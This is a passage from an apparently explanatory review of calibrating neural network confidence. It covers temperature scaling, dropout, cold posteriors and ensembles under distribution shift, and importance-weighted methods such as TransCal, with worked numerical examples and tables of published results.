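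Laves and colleagues also report that scaled dropout uncertainty beat an ensemble of five networks at rejecting bad predictions, and that it detects unfamiliar images. Scaling can't explain these results, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same number leaves their order unchanged. For any given number of rejections, the model rejects the same images with or without $s$. Scaling only helps people who want to set the threshold in meaningful units, such as millimetres.

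Dropout doesn't always underestimate uncertainty. In *Predictive uncertainty on improved astrophysics recovery from multifield cosmology* (2022), a dropout network that inferred properties of the universe from simulated maps gave standard deviations that were far too large, and the fitted factor had to shrink them. This is consistent with the earlier point that a fixed dropout rate can produce too much spread.

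### When one factor isn't enough

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor $s$ can correct them all only if they are all wrong by the same proportion. Suppose half of the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and typical errors of 3, and the other half have a standard deviation of 4 and typical errors of 5. The average squared standardised error is 5.28, so $s = 2.30$, and the corrected standard deviations are 2.3 and 9.2. The first is still too small, and the second has gone from slightly too small to almost twice what it should be.

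*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version with an offset, which changes the variance to $a\sigma^2 + b$. In the example, $a = 1.07$ and $b = 7.93$ correct both halves exactly. A positive $b$ makes sense if the model misses a source of error that affects every input equally, such as measurement noise. *Calibration of A Regression Network Based on the Predictive Variance* fits a function that makes the factor depend on the predicted variance. Unlike a single factor, such a function could change how the predictions rank by uncertainty, unless it is constrained to be increasing.

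### Comparing approximate posteriors at their best temperatures

Dropout is one of many ways to approximate a posterior. Variational inference more often uses an independent normal distribution for each weight. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss to fit a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. Researchers usually compare these methods by their log-likelihood on test data, which is the NLL with the sign reversed.

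Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that such comparisons are fair only if each method is scored at its own best temperature. Otherwise, a method can score best just because its default temperature of 1 suits the dataset. They call the corrected measure the calibrated log-likelihood. To compute it, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and score it on the other, then repeat this five times and average the results.

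Fitting the temperature changed the rankings. On ImageNet, giving each member of an ensemble a different random crop of the image improved accuracy but worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood at a temperature of 1. With fitted temperatures, the ensemble with random crops had the better log-likelihood, because the extreme crops had harmed only its calibration, which a temperature can repair. On CIFAR-100, ensembles of separately trained networks moved up to first place for two architectures after calibration.

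The correction was least flattering to the Bayesian methods. These are the NLLs on CIFAR-10 at each method's best temperature, with ten passes or ten networks where there is an average:

| Network | Single network | Dropout | Variational | Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.148 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.150 | not tested | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-164 | 0.144 | not tested | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.107 |
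| WideResNet | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.095 |

On every architecture except VGG16, a single network with a temperature roughly matched the variational and Laplace methods. Those methods had looked clearly better before calibration, so fitting a temperature could provide most of their advantage.

Ashukha and colleagues also measured how many separately trained networks it would take to match each method. On CIFAR-10, 100 dropout passes were equivalent to an ensemble of 1.4 networks for the WideResNet and 1.1 for VGG16. These are small gains for anyone who uses MC dropout mainly to get better probabilities.

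Comparing methods by their calibrated log-likelihood seems right when there is labelled data to fit a temperature. Without such data, people have to use a method uncalibrated, so the uncalibrated score is the relevant one. The calibrated log-likelihood is also a weaker measure of uncertainty than its name suggests. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 before calibration. We should expect this, because a good temperature removes much of the calibration error and leaves mostly refinement error.

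### Rewarding certainty when the model is right

All of the temperatures so far minimise NLL. In *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, Ranganath Krishnan and Omesh Tickoo of Intel Labs fit $T$ with a different loss. They call a prediction certain if its entropy is below a threshold, which they place halfway between the average entropy of the correct predictions and that of the wrong ones. A prediction counts as good if it is correct and certain, or wrong and uncertain. Their score is the share of good predictions, and the loss is minus its logarithm:

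$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{n_{\text{correct, certain}} + n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n}$$

Counts don't change smoothly with $T$, so weights replace them. For example, a correct and certain prediction with confidence $p$ and entropy $u$ gets the weight $p\,(1-\tanh u)$, and a wrong and certain one gets $(1-p)(1-\tanh u)$.

With these weights, the loss can reach its minimum of zero however many mistakes the network makes. As $T$ goes to zero, a single network becomes 100% confident in every prediction, so every wrong prediction has a weight of $1-p = 0$. A fit that found this global minimum would make the network totally overconfident. In practice the optimiser must have stopped at a more sensible local minimum, since the temperature it found reduced the ECE of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 4.6% to 2.1%.

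The main experiments used variational networks and images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. At the most severe level, the new temperature lowered the variational network's average ECE from 23.9% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.9% to 8.0% on ImageNet. Adding the loss to training gave even lower ECEs of 13.7% and 5.4%. However, the temperature barely changed the NLL on ImageNet, from 4.865 to 4.860.

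It is doubtful whether the new loss caused these gains. The tables of calibration errors in the appendix omit the most useful comparison, the same variational network with an ordinary temperature. Both temperatures were tested on the single CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary temperature reduced its ECE on the most corrupted images from 31.5% to 19.9%, while the new one reduced it only to 27.7%.

Krishnan and Tickoo also tested whether entropy can be used to distinguish blurred images from clean ones, by measuring how often a blurred image has the higher entropy. For the variational network on CIFAR-10, this figure fell from 85.9% to 81.1% with an ordinary temperature and to 81.2% with one chosen using their loss. On ImageNet, both temperatures raised it slightly. Training with the loss raised it to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the loss looks much more useful for training than for choosing a temperature.

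### Cold posteriors

Bayesian deep learning has a second temperature, which acts on the weights instead of the predictions. It applies the power form to the posterior:

$$p_\tau(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\bigr]^{1/\tau}$$

A cold posterior, one with $\tau$ below 1, concentrates on the weights that fit best, as if the dataset and the prior both counted more than once.

The posterior temperature and the output temperature have different effects. Suppose an input's logit gap varies with the weights, and under the posterior it is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The averaged confidence is about 87%. Cooling the posterior to $\tau = 1/4$ halves the standard deviation of the gap and raises the confidence to 93%. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on a single setting of the weights, and the confidence approaches 95.3%, the softmax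 of a gap of 3. Lowering the output temperature towards zero would instead raise the confidence to 100%. A very cold posterior therefore behaves like a single trained network and is overconfident in the same way.

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of an image classifier and a text classifier, and found that the posterior at $\tau = 1$ predicted worse than ordinary training, while much colder posteriors predicted better. This was a problem for Bayesian deep learning, because $\tau = 1$ should give the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right.

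Most of the later explanations blame the prior or the likelihood:

- **Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison pointed out that benchmark datasets tend to keep only images whose labels several people agree on. Each label then carries the evidence of several, which justifies counting it more than once.
- **Data augmentation.** Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled posteriors with a far more expensive and accurate method in 2021, and found that the advantage of cold posteriors largely disappeared when they trained without randomly altered copies of the images.
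- **Poor priors.** The usual independent normal prior over the weights may favour unrealistic functions, and a cold posterior could make up for some of that.

These explanations can all be partly true. Izmailov's result is probably the most informative because it removed the effect rather than only explaining it.

Practitioners had been cooling posteriors for years without using the term. In variational inference, they often multiply the KL penalty by a number below 1. A weight of 0.1 has the same minimum as counting every training example ten times, which sharpens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. On the CIFAR datasets, Ashukha and colleagues multiplied the penalty, apart from weight decay, by 0.0001 or less, because variational networks tend to underfit otherwise. For the Laplace approximation, they used held-out data to tune the amount of noise in the weights, and the best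 value ranged from 0.004 for a WideResNet to 6.8 for an ImageNet network.

Their rule about fair comparisons also applies to cold posteriors. Cooling the posterior changes the confidence of the averaged predictions, so some of the improvement in log-likelihood at an output temperature of 1 may be a calibration effect that a fitted $T$ could achieve with less computation. But Wenzel and colleagues also found improvements in accuracy, which an output temperature can hardly explain.

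## What happens to a fixed temperature when the data change?

A temperature suits data like the calibration set. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training and calibration data. The model's accuracy and logits may then both change, and the old temperature stays right only if the scaled confidences still match the accuracy.

The two-class network with a logit gap of 4 on every input shows the problem. With 80% of its predictions correct, it needed $T = 2.885$. Suppose that fog now lowers its accuracy to 60%. If the gap stays at 4, the corrected confidence stays at 80%, which is 20 points too high. The right temperature would be

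$$T = \frac{4}{\ln(0.60/0.40)} = \frac{4}{0.405} = 9.87$$

The old temperature is still right only if the fog also shrinks the gap to $2.885 \times 0.405$, or 1.17. These are some of the possibilities:

| Gap in fog | Accuracy | Confidence, no temperature | Confidence, old temperature | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 98.2% | 80.0% | 9.87 |
| 2 | 60% | 88.1% | 66.7% | 4.93 |
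| 1.17 | 60% | 76.3% | 60.0% | 2.885 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 1.23 |

In the first row, the old temperature reduces the NLL from 1.62 to 0.78, which is still worse than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time. In the last row, the gap has shrunk so much that the old temperature makes the network underconfident, and it would have been better not to scale the logits.

We can measure the logit gap without labels. If it falls from 4 to 2, the network has become less confident, but we need labels to measure accuracy and tell whether confidence has fallen enough to match it.

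### Far from the training data

For one very common kind of network, the gap eventually grows as inputs become stranger. ReLU networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes the logits by a linear formula within each one. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ never leaves its region again, and the logit of class $k$ is

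$$z_k = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the top class and any other therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from a constant, and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the region.

Dividing by $T$ slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it. If the gap is 4 at the edge of the training data and proportional to the distance, a temperature of 2.885 gives a confidence of 80% at the edge, 94% at twice the distance and 99.9% at five times the distance.

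The theorem holds only when inputs can go arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It is also of little use for predicting the effect of mild shifts, such as a slight blur. But the problem does come from the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits shrink with distance from the training examples, give nearly uniform predictions far from those examples.

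MC dropout is a partial exception. With its mask fixed, each pass is a separate ReLU network, so far from the data its probability for one class approaches 100%, but that class may differ between passes. If it is cat in 15 of 25 passes and dog in the other 10, the averaged probability of cat approaches 60%. The disagreement between passes keeps the confidence down, and the temperature does not affect this limit.

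### The test from 2019

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what was to their knowledge the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They fitted the temperature on ordinary validation data and then changed the test data in several ways:

- They rotated handwritten digits, or slid them sideways, by increasing amounts.
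- They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five strengths each.
- They trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and gave it posts on ten other topics.
- They took a dataset of 37 million advertisements, where the task is to predict clicks, and replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

The methods included a plain network, the same network with a temperature, MC dropout, variational inference with normally distributed weights, and an ensemble of ten networks. For three of the datasets, they published quartiles over all the shifted test sets. Lower is better throughout, and the ECEs are in per cent:

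| Data | Measure | Plain | Temperature | MC dropout | Variational | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median ECE | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper-quartile ECE | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | Median ECE | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | not run | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | Upper-quartile ECE | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | not run | 5.3 |
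| ImageNet | Median Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | not run | 0.667 |
| Ads | Median ECE | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Ads | Upper-quartile ECE | 13.5 | 14.9 | 11.6 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| Ads | Median Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.366 |

(The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but the published figures must be sums, since an average over ten classes couldn't exceed 0.2.)

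On photographs, this study found that the temperature fitted before the shift was still clearly better than no scaling, though it helped less as the corruption got worse. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by about 60% and the upper-quartile ECE by less than 40%. On ImageNet, the two reductions were about 30% and 20%. People often cite the study as evidence that temperature scaling fails under shift, which overstates its results on photographs.

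The ensemble beat the temperature in every row, and by more under severe corruption. But for mild corruptions of CIFAR-10 the temperature did better, with a lower-quartile ECE of 2.2% against the ensemble's 3.1%. Some of the ensemble's lead in Brier score comes from its higher accuracy, and a temperature can't raise accuracy. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the normal one at medium to high levels of corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the lead. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but that still requires training and running all five.

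Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling" on the two image datasets, but their ImageNet results don't fully support this. Dropout had a lower ECE than temperature scaling there, though its Brier score was worse than the plain network's. On CIFAR-10, dropout and temperature scaling were nearly tied at the upper quartile.

Variational inference was the least predictable method. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily rotated ones. It failed on the ads, with an ECE of 25% and a Brier score of 0.51. Users clicked on about a quarter of the ads, so a model would get these scores by being almost certain that nobody ever clicks.

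The results for text are shown only in plots, where temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty on unfamiliar topics. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of most familiar images, so this result is less impressive than it seems.

### When the old temperature does harm

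Of the three datasets in the table, temperature scaling was worse than no scaling only on the ads. The published NLLs imply that this happened because the fitted temperature was below 1. With two classes, an infinite temperature gives an NLL of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. For one network, the NLL is convex in $1/T$, so if it is above 0.693 at $T = 1$, every higher temperature lowers it. The plain network's median NLL on the shifted ads was 0.788, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.829.

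That makes sense for a network that had seen each training example only once. It was probably a little underconfident on ordinary ads, so fitting the temperature sharpened its predictions. Once the random features had made the network overconfident, the sharpening increased that overconfidence.

Shift usually makes networks overconfident. A temperature above 1 that was fitted before the shift should therefore still help, because it lowers confidence, though generally not by enough. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it should make the overconfidence worse.

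The rule helps explain a newer result that seems much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers froze every encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features for each of four satellite datasets, and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. Then they covered the test images with synthetic cloud.

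At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy over all the encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and the temperature did not improve average calibration. The average ECE of the satellite encoders was 0.400 without a temperature and 0.403 with one. For the general-purpose encoders, it was 0.241 without and 0.251 with.

But the average hides large differences between encoders. Here are five of the 16, with ECEs in per cent:

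| Encoder | Clean images | Cloud | Cloud, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 6.2 | 59 | 52 |
| OLMo-Base | 4.4 | 44 | 42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.4 | 28 | 27 |
| DOFA-Base | 3.9 | 26 | 30 |
| Swin-Tiny | 6.4 | 9 | 16 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE for six encoders and raised it for ten. The ECE changed most for Prithvi and Swin-Tiny, which had the largest calibration errors on clean images. Prithvi was probably overconfident on those images and got a temperature above 1, while Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident and got one below 1. Most of the others were already nearly calibrated on clean images, so their temperatures would have been close to 1 and had little effect on any images. The same would apply to the well-calibrated image models that Minderer and colleagues tested.

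At the highest cloud level, temperature scaling lowered the average NLL by about 0.31, and practically all of that reduction came from one encoder, Prithvi.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five linear classifiers, which helped somewhat but left most of the error. The classifiers shared the same frozen features, so they had much less room to disagree than Ovadia's ten separately trained networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. As the cloud thickened, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions gradually stopped improving accuracy, so confidence no longer separated good predictions from bad ones.

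The clouds were artificial, and nobody retrained the encoders, so a fully trained network might behave differently. With accuracy down to 34%, this test is also much harsher than most of Ovadia's.

### One parameter may still be enough

When the data shift, a model may need only a different temperature, and none of the evidence above shows that it needs a more complicated correction. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out that temperature for a simple graph neural network. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social platform, partly from the features of each node's neighbours.

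In Bahi's model there are two equally common classes. The features of one average $r$ in some direction and those of the other $-r$, with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. The network averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours and applies a linear classifier. If a neighbour belongs to the node's own class with probability $h$, this average has, for a node of the first class,

$$\text{mean } (2h-1)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } \frac{4h(1-h)\,r^2+\sigma^2}{d}$$

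With many neighbours it is approximately normal. So the logits of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variance, which is the case where Berta and colleagues showed that a temperature of $s^2/2m$ is exactly right. Suppose the network is calibrated on a graph with $h = h_s$ and then moves to one with $h = h_t$. With $\rho = r^2/\sigma^2$, the temperature it needs is

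$$T^* = \frac{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}$$

The number of neighbours cancels out. For $\rho = 1$, a network calibrated where 80% of neighbours share a node's class becomes overconfident if the share falls to 60%, and needs a temperature of 3.59. At 50% the neighbours carry no information and the required temperature is infinite. If the share rises to 90%, the neighbours are more informative, so the network becomes underconfident and needs a temperature of 0.62. So a shift to easier data can cause underconfidence.

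Extra noise in the features works in one direction only. If the noise variance rises from $\sigma^2$ to $(1+\gamma)\sigma^2$ and $h$ stays the same, the formula becomes

$$T^* = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1+4h(1-h)\rho}$$

which is always above 1.

In simulations, the predicted temperature correlated almost perfectly with the best one ($r = 0.99$), with an average error of 0.11. This mostly checks the mathematics, because the simulated graphs satisfy the assumptions apart from having a limited number of neighbours. The more interesting test uses five real graphs with noise added to their features. These are the ECEs in per cent:

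| Graph | No temperature | Old temperature | Temperature from shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 14.5 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 8.5 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 13.2 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| minesweeper | 12.3 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| questions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The old temperature helped on four graphs and did harm on one. On all five, a single temperature fitted with labels from the shifted graph brought the ECE below 2.5%. So the old correction failed because its value was out of date, and one parameter was still enough. (Finding the new value without labels is a much harder problem.)

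The exception fits the rule about temperatures below 1. Before Bahi added noise to roman-empire, the network's confidence was 7 points below its accuracy, so the fitted temperature was presumably below 1. With the strongest noise, its confidence was 57 points above its accuracy. The gap therefore changed sign on this graph, although Bahi writes that it never does as the noise increases.

The noise in these tests affected every node in the same way. If only half of the nodes are noisy, the noisy and clean nodes need different temperatures, as the night-time and daytime photographs did in the earlier example. The theory also assumes a linear classifier, so its formula is at best approximate for deeper graph networks.

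### Ensembles and dropout with a temperature

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificial corruptions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that occur in practice, such as a new mammography scanner, a different staining procedure for tissue samples, or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, regardless of the correction used with them, so Ovadia's main finding holds beyond synthetic blur and noise.

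They also found that scaling each network in an ensemble separately before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on the shifted data than scaling after averaging. On familiar data, scaling after averaging was better for five of the eight tasks.

The underconfidence that Rahaman and Thiery found in averages of calibrated networks is a likely explanation. It offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes, but averaging first and scaling afterwards removes this underconfidence. Someone who expects the data to change therefore has a reason to reconsider the advice to average first, although scaling before averaging gives slightly worse calibration until the data change.

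The results for ensembles don't automatically carry over to dropout. The temperature that Laves and colleagues put inside the average is fitted to the averaged passes, so it leaves no such margin either. Still, disagreement between passes could let the confidence fall when the data change, even at a fixed temperature. Suppose every pass has a gap of 4 and the temperature is 2.885, so that each pass gives its favourite class 80%. On familiar inputs all passes agree, and the average is 80% too. If fog makes a third of the passes switch to the other class, the average becomes

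$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.20 = 0.60$$

which is exactly the accuracy in the foggy example. With a single network, the same temperature would have left the confidence at 80%.

Experiments are needed to show whether real dropout passes disagree by the right amount, but a brief search found no direct test of how well temperature-scaled dropout stays calibrated under shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested dropout and temperature scaling separately but never together. Laves and colleagues combined them, but in their test with out-of-distribution images they tracked the average entropy of a batch, which does not measure calibration. The closest evidence is from Krishnan and Tickoo's variational network, which was still poorly calibrated on the most corrupted CIFAR-10 images after they had fitted a temperature.

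*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) applies MC dropout to brain scans, but fits the temperature to the logits with dropout off. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of two networks from around 7% to 2% or less on ordinary test scans. The networks were underconfident, so the average temperature was 0.62. If a new scanner made them overconfident, a temperature that low would increase their overconfidence.

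In Ovadia's results, dropout throughout the network, without a temperature, reduced the median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 12.7% to 3.4%. With dropout only before the last layer, the median was 13.6%. Laves and colleagues used last-layer dropout in their 2019 experiments. It leaves the layers that process the image the same in every pass, so the predictions have little room to vary, even for an unusual image. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout reduced the median ECE from 10.2% to 7.1%, about as much as a temperature did.

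### When the labels change

A temperature can also be wrong because the labels used to fit it differ from the ones that matter in use. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares ordinary labels with the full spread of human judgements on two datasets. One has about 51 judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other has 100 judgements for each of many pairs of sentences, on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

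Dogah trained three ResNets for the images and adapted three small language models for the sentences, then fitted a temperature for each model in the usual way, with one label per example. He fitted a second temperature for each model to half of the human judgements and compared the two temperatures on the other half by Brier score. The second temperature was higher in all nine combinations of model and data, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. It improved the Brier score by only 0.002 or 0.003 for images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences.

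The second temperature scored better every time, but this means little because Dogah fitted it to the same score and the same kind of labels that he used to judge it. The size of the difference is more informative, and it is tiny for photographs of cats and lorries.

The problem arises when labels are chosen by majority vote, which hides disagreement between people. Dogah says that temperature scaling assumes each example has one certain label, but this isn't quite the cause. Suppose that for each question in a calibration set, 70% of people would give the same answer. If each label comes from one person chosen at random, about 70% of the labels will match the majority answer, and fitting the temperature will push the confidence towards 70%. The NLL depends linearly on the labels, so on average one random judgement per example leads to the same temperature as the full distribution of judgements.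 But if each label is a majority vote, every label will match the majority answer, and fitting will push the confidence towards 100%.

For the sentences, the examples also changed. The ordinary temperature came from a general validation set, while the 100-judgement dataset consists of examples chosen for their ambiguity. On one of that dataset's two parts, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time. The second temperature also lowered the ordinary ECE there, from between 15% and 24% to around 5%. Ordinary ECE ignores disagreement, so much of the improvement on that part must come from adjusting to harder examples.

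Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with model size. The gap rose from 0.045 to 0.053 on one set of sentences, but the largest model was also by far the least accurate on that set. On the other set, the order was reversed. These models are small by current standards, so the results are not a good basis for extrapolating to large ones.

The problem with majority votes is easy to fix if several people have labelled each calibration example. Fitting the temperature to all of their answers, or to one picked at random for each example, keeps the disagreement that a majority vote discards.

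## Can the temperature be made to follow the data?

On Bahi's shifted graphs, one temperature was enough as long as it was fitted on labelled examples of the shifted data. People who deploy a network rarely have such labels, so they need another way to find the temperature. The available methods differ mainly in whether they need unlabelled examples of the new data, labelled data from several related sources, or only the original training data.

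### Reweighting the calibration set

Suppose the calibration inputs follow a density $p(x)$, the source, and the inputs in use follow $q(x)$, the target. Importance weighting makes each calibration example count in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in the target. With $\ell_T(x,y)$ for the NLL of one example at temperature $T$, the average loss on the target is

$$\int q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell_T(x,y)\,dx = \int p(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell_T(x,y)\,dx, \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

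The right side is an average over the source, where labels exist. So one can fit $T$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell_T(x_i,y_i)$$

on the ordinary calibration set. The weights are never negative, so this loss is still convex in $1/T$.

The derivation assumes that labels depend on inputs in the same way in the source and target data, a condition called covariate shift. It also assumes that the source covers the target, meaning that $p(x)$ is positive wherever $q(x)$ is. For example, if the calibration set contains no foggy photographs, reweighting it cannot make it represent them.

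The earlier network had a logit gap of 4 on every input and was right on 98% of daytime photographs and 62% of night-time ones. With equal numbers of both in the calibration set, the temperature was 2.885. If 90% of the photographs in use are taken at night, the weights are 0.2 for day and 1.8 for night, the weighted accuracy is 65.6%, and the temperature rises to 6.20.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the usual measure, by which $n$ weighted examples are worth about $n/(1+\chi^2)$ unweighted ones, where $1+\chi^2$ is the average squared weight over the source. In the example that average is 1.64, so 1,000 examples are worth about 610. But if only 1% of the calibration photographs were from the night, each night photograph would have a weight of 90, and 1,000 examples would be worth about 12. The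 temperature would then depend almost entirely on the ten night photographs. The fitted temperature would be 2.66 if the network got eight of them right, and 20.8 if it got five right.

A shift that doesn't matter for prediction can also inflate the weights. In an example from the same paper, moving one irrelevant input variable by 2.5 standard deviations pushes $\chi^2$ above 500, and ignoring that variable solves the problem. But ignoring a relevant variable is dangerous. The day and night photographs have identical logits, so weights computed from the logits alone would show no shift.

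The densities of real images are unknown, so the weights have to be estimated too. The standard method is to train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability $g$ of coming from the source, then $w = (1-g)/g$. When $g$ is small, small errors in it change the weight a lot. For example, an estimate of 1% when the true probability is 2% raises the weight from 49 to 99.

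Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a method with four steps:

1. Train a new layer on top of the network's features so that source and target inputs look alike to a discriminator, while the new features still predict the source labels.
2. Retrain the discriminator on the new features, and calibrate it with a temperature of its own.
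3. Compute a weight for each labelled source example held out for calibration.
4. Fit $T$ by minimising the weighted squared error. (They use the Brier score where the derivation above uses NLL.)

The new layer is there to bring the two distributions closer together and so keep the weights small. It also means that the full method is no longer a one-parameter correction. They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of office objects. These are some of the ECEs on the target, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

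| Source and target | None | Ordinary temperature | Weights only | New layer and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR photos to Amazon pictures | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

The first row has no shift, and the method does almost no harm there. Weights alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but from MNIST to SVHN they gave more than double the error of an ordinary temperature. Few handwritten digits look like photographed house numbers, so nearly all the weights were close to zero, and Park and colleagues found that they varied drastically between runs of the same algorithm on the same data.

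The last row shows a different failure. The network was right on only 30% of the Amazon pictures, and the ordinary temperature raised its average confidence from 65% to 96%. The calibration set had just 74 images, so the network probably made almost no mistakes on it and the fit drove $T$ towards zero. Weights can make mistakes count for more only if the calibration set contains some.

When weighting fails, it is hard to tell which assumption was wrong. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) rightly does not conclude that the labels have shifted just because one set of estimated weights didn't work.

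### Shrinking the weights

In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) start from networks already adapted to the target using unlabelled images. They found that this adaptation raises accuracy on the target but also raises ECE. Their method, TransCal, estimates the weights with a discriminator and then makes two changes.

TransCal replaces each weight $w$ by $w^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ a weight of 100 becomes 10, and at $\lambda = 0$ every weight becomes 1, so there is no correction for the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the variance down. TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and $T$ together by minimising the estimated ECE on the target. This seems to me the weakest step in the method,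 or at least the hardest to justify, because the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest estimate needn't give the most accurate one.

The other change is a pair of control variates, a standard way to reduce noise. The weights should average 1, for instance, so if they average 1.2 in the sample, TransCal uses the correlation between the weights and the error to correct the estimate. On Office-Home, a set of object pictures in four styles such as clip art and photographs, TransCal had an average ECE of 13.5%. This rose to 14.5% without the exponent and to 18.6% without the control variates, which is worse than with an ordinary temperature.

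The table gives ECEs on the target in per cent for three ways of adapting the network (CDAN, MDD and MCD). The last column is a temperature fitted with the target's labels:

| Target data | Network | None | Ordinary temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | CDAN | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home | MDD | 22.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
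| Office-Home | MCD | 28.4 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Real photos, after training on rendered ones | MDD | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Real photos, after training on rendered ones | MCD | 25.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

TransCal closed between 31% and 72% of the gap between the ordinary temperature and the one fitted with labels. The remaining gap is about six or seven points in every row except one, where it is nearly nine. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled target images might do better, since at an accuracy of 68%, sampling error would typically put the average confidence about 4 points off. So anyone who can label a hundred target images should probably do that before estimating a density ratio.

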